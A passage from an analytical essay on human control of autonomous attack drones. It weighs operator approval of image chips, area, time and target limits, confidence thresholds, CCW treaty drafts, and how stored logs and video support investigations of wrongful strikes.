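The criticism applies more to the last two questions than to the first two. With a sharp chip, an operator can see that a supposed tank is a haystack and stop the attack, which is real control over the first question. The operator may also spot a red cross on a vehicle, which helps with the second. On the other two, the critics are largely right. An operator who sees only six metres of ground beyond each end of a truck has no basis for approving the risk to a whole street, and can't tell who has arrived since the drone took the picture.

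### A chip or no check at all

The case for letting a person approve targets from image chips is that the alternatives are worse. DARPA's Bradford Tousley wanted some low-bandwidth link to keep a person involved when jamming blocks video. Without one, a commander might let the drone attack by itself, or fire artillery at a reported position without any picture.

An operator's check can prevent most of a drone's wrongful attacks. In the earlier example with 10 targets among 1,000 objects, it prevented about 16 of the 20 that the drone would have made by itself.

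But this comparison assumes that the same missions would go ahead with or without the operator. Commanders may approve a flight over a village because a person will check each target, when they would never have sent a fully autonomous drone there. Any wrongful attack on such a flight adds to the total. The operator in the example approves a fifth of the false reports, so wrongful attacks would increase overall if the check led commanders to fly more than five times as many missions under the same conditions.

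A chip is clearly better than no picture for identifying the object, and it may show weapons or markings. It shows little about who else is nearby and nothing about what has changed since it was captured. The argument is therefore convincing for a tank on an open plain, where few civilians are likely to be near. In a town, the attacker also has to compare attacking on the basis of the chip with not attacking at all.

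### Deciding before the drone takes off

In several governments' view, much of the human judgement takes place before the attack. Israel's delegate said people can exercise judgement when they design the system, set its operating limits, plan the mission and decide whether to activate it. Canada accepts direct or indirect control, before or during an attack. Singapore's delegate objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout the operation, because an air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat.

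The delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, said the law does not necessarily demand direct control over a weapon, but requires people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The ICRC therefore wants limits on targets, time and area to be compulsory. Canada's delegate said states did not have to apply all the proposed measures and should adapt them to their circumstances.

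Limits on the area can make a label more believable. Suppose planners have good intelligence and confine the drone to a place where 100 of 1,000 objects are targets instead of 10. The detector and operator work as before, so the operator approves 81 real targets and 3.6 other objects:

81 ÷ (81 + 3.6) = 96 per cent,

up from 67 per cent. If the intelligence is wrong, the gain disappears, and the operator won't see that in the chips.

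Limiting the types of target helps settle whether an object is military. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A detector could correctly label the bus both during and after its military use. The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because they might attack fighters who are wounded or surrendering.

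Limiting the area of an attack can also protect bystanders better than a chip can, but only where planners have good reason to think that no civilians will be there, as on some stretches of open sea. In a town, an area limit can't separate civilians from the target. Time limits also have to be short, because civilians can walk into the area. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 840 metres in ten minutes, so planners who authorise attacks for that long need to know about people well outside the area.

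Setting a confidence threshold is another form of early control. Kahn and colleagues discuss Lavender, software that the Israeli military used to identify suspected fighters in Gaza. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike are probably wrong, and say that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. A commander who sets a threshold makes a decision about risk but, as the tests of detectors in new places showed, may not know how many errors that threshold will allow.

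Limits set in advance and operator approval of image chips are most useful together. Planners can keep the drone away from civilians and restrict it to distinctive military equipment, while the operator checks that each object matches its label. If planners can't predict who will be near the target, these measures aren't enough, and the operator needs a wider and more recent view of the area before approving.

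### What a stored report can prove

The December draft requires states to have effective ways to investigate incidents that may break the law, but it does not specify what data a drone or ground station must keep. Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that drafters had removed a requirement for the weapons' effects to be traceable and explainable. By July, the draft again required traceability and explainability, according to the ICRC's paper.

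A stored detection report can establish what the drone sent the operator. If the chip shows a red cross on the roof, investigators can ask why the operator approved the attack. If the ground station also logged when the operator opened and approved the report, they can tell whether the review took four seconds or two minutes, and how old the picture was by then. If the operator had to record an answer before seeing the label, the record would also show whether they changed it afterwards. Linking each report to the previous one by a code, as Venkat and Anjali's software does, makes it possible to detect later tampering.

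Such a record is useful legally because investigators have to judge an attack by what was known at the time. Britain's declaration refers to information "reasonably available" to the people deciding. That could include a wider image that the operator never requested, so the log also needs to show the link speed and which images were still stored on the drone. Investigators need these details to tell whether a better check was feasible. They also need the detector's version and settings, which the operator may never have seen.

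The report can't show what the software left out. Even with a count of the objects the software detected but did not describe, investigators can't tell whether they were people or parked cars. Running the software again may not reproduce the decision either, as Venkat and Anjali found in repeated runs.

In the Ramadi case, analysts recognised the child only by going back over the video. Investigators of the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes could also compare footage with what the crews had believed. If the operators in these cases had worked from a chip and nobody had kept the video, investigators would have only the same chip and little chance of finding the mistake.

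A drone can store its video on a cheap memory card, since an hour at the 7.71 megabits per second of Venkat and Anjali's recording takes about 3.5 gigabytes. Getting the card back is harder, especially from a one-way attack drone, because the impact destroys the card.

A one-way drone could send a wider picture between approval and impact. At 50,000 bits per second, a picture of the surrounding 100 by 100 metres takes about 42 seconds to send. It might arrive in time for the operator to abort the attack. If it arrived too late, investigators would at least have a record of some of the people in the open near the target. On a slower link there may be time to send only one more image chip, and investigators would have to visit the site and speak to survivors, which American investigators rarely did in Iraq and Syria.
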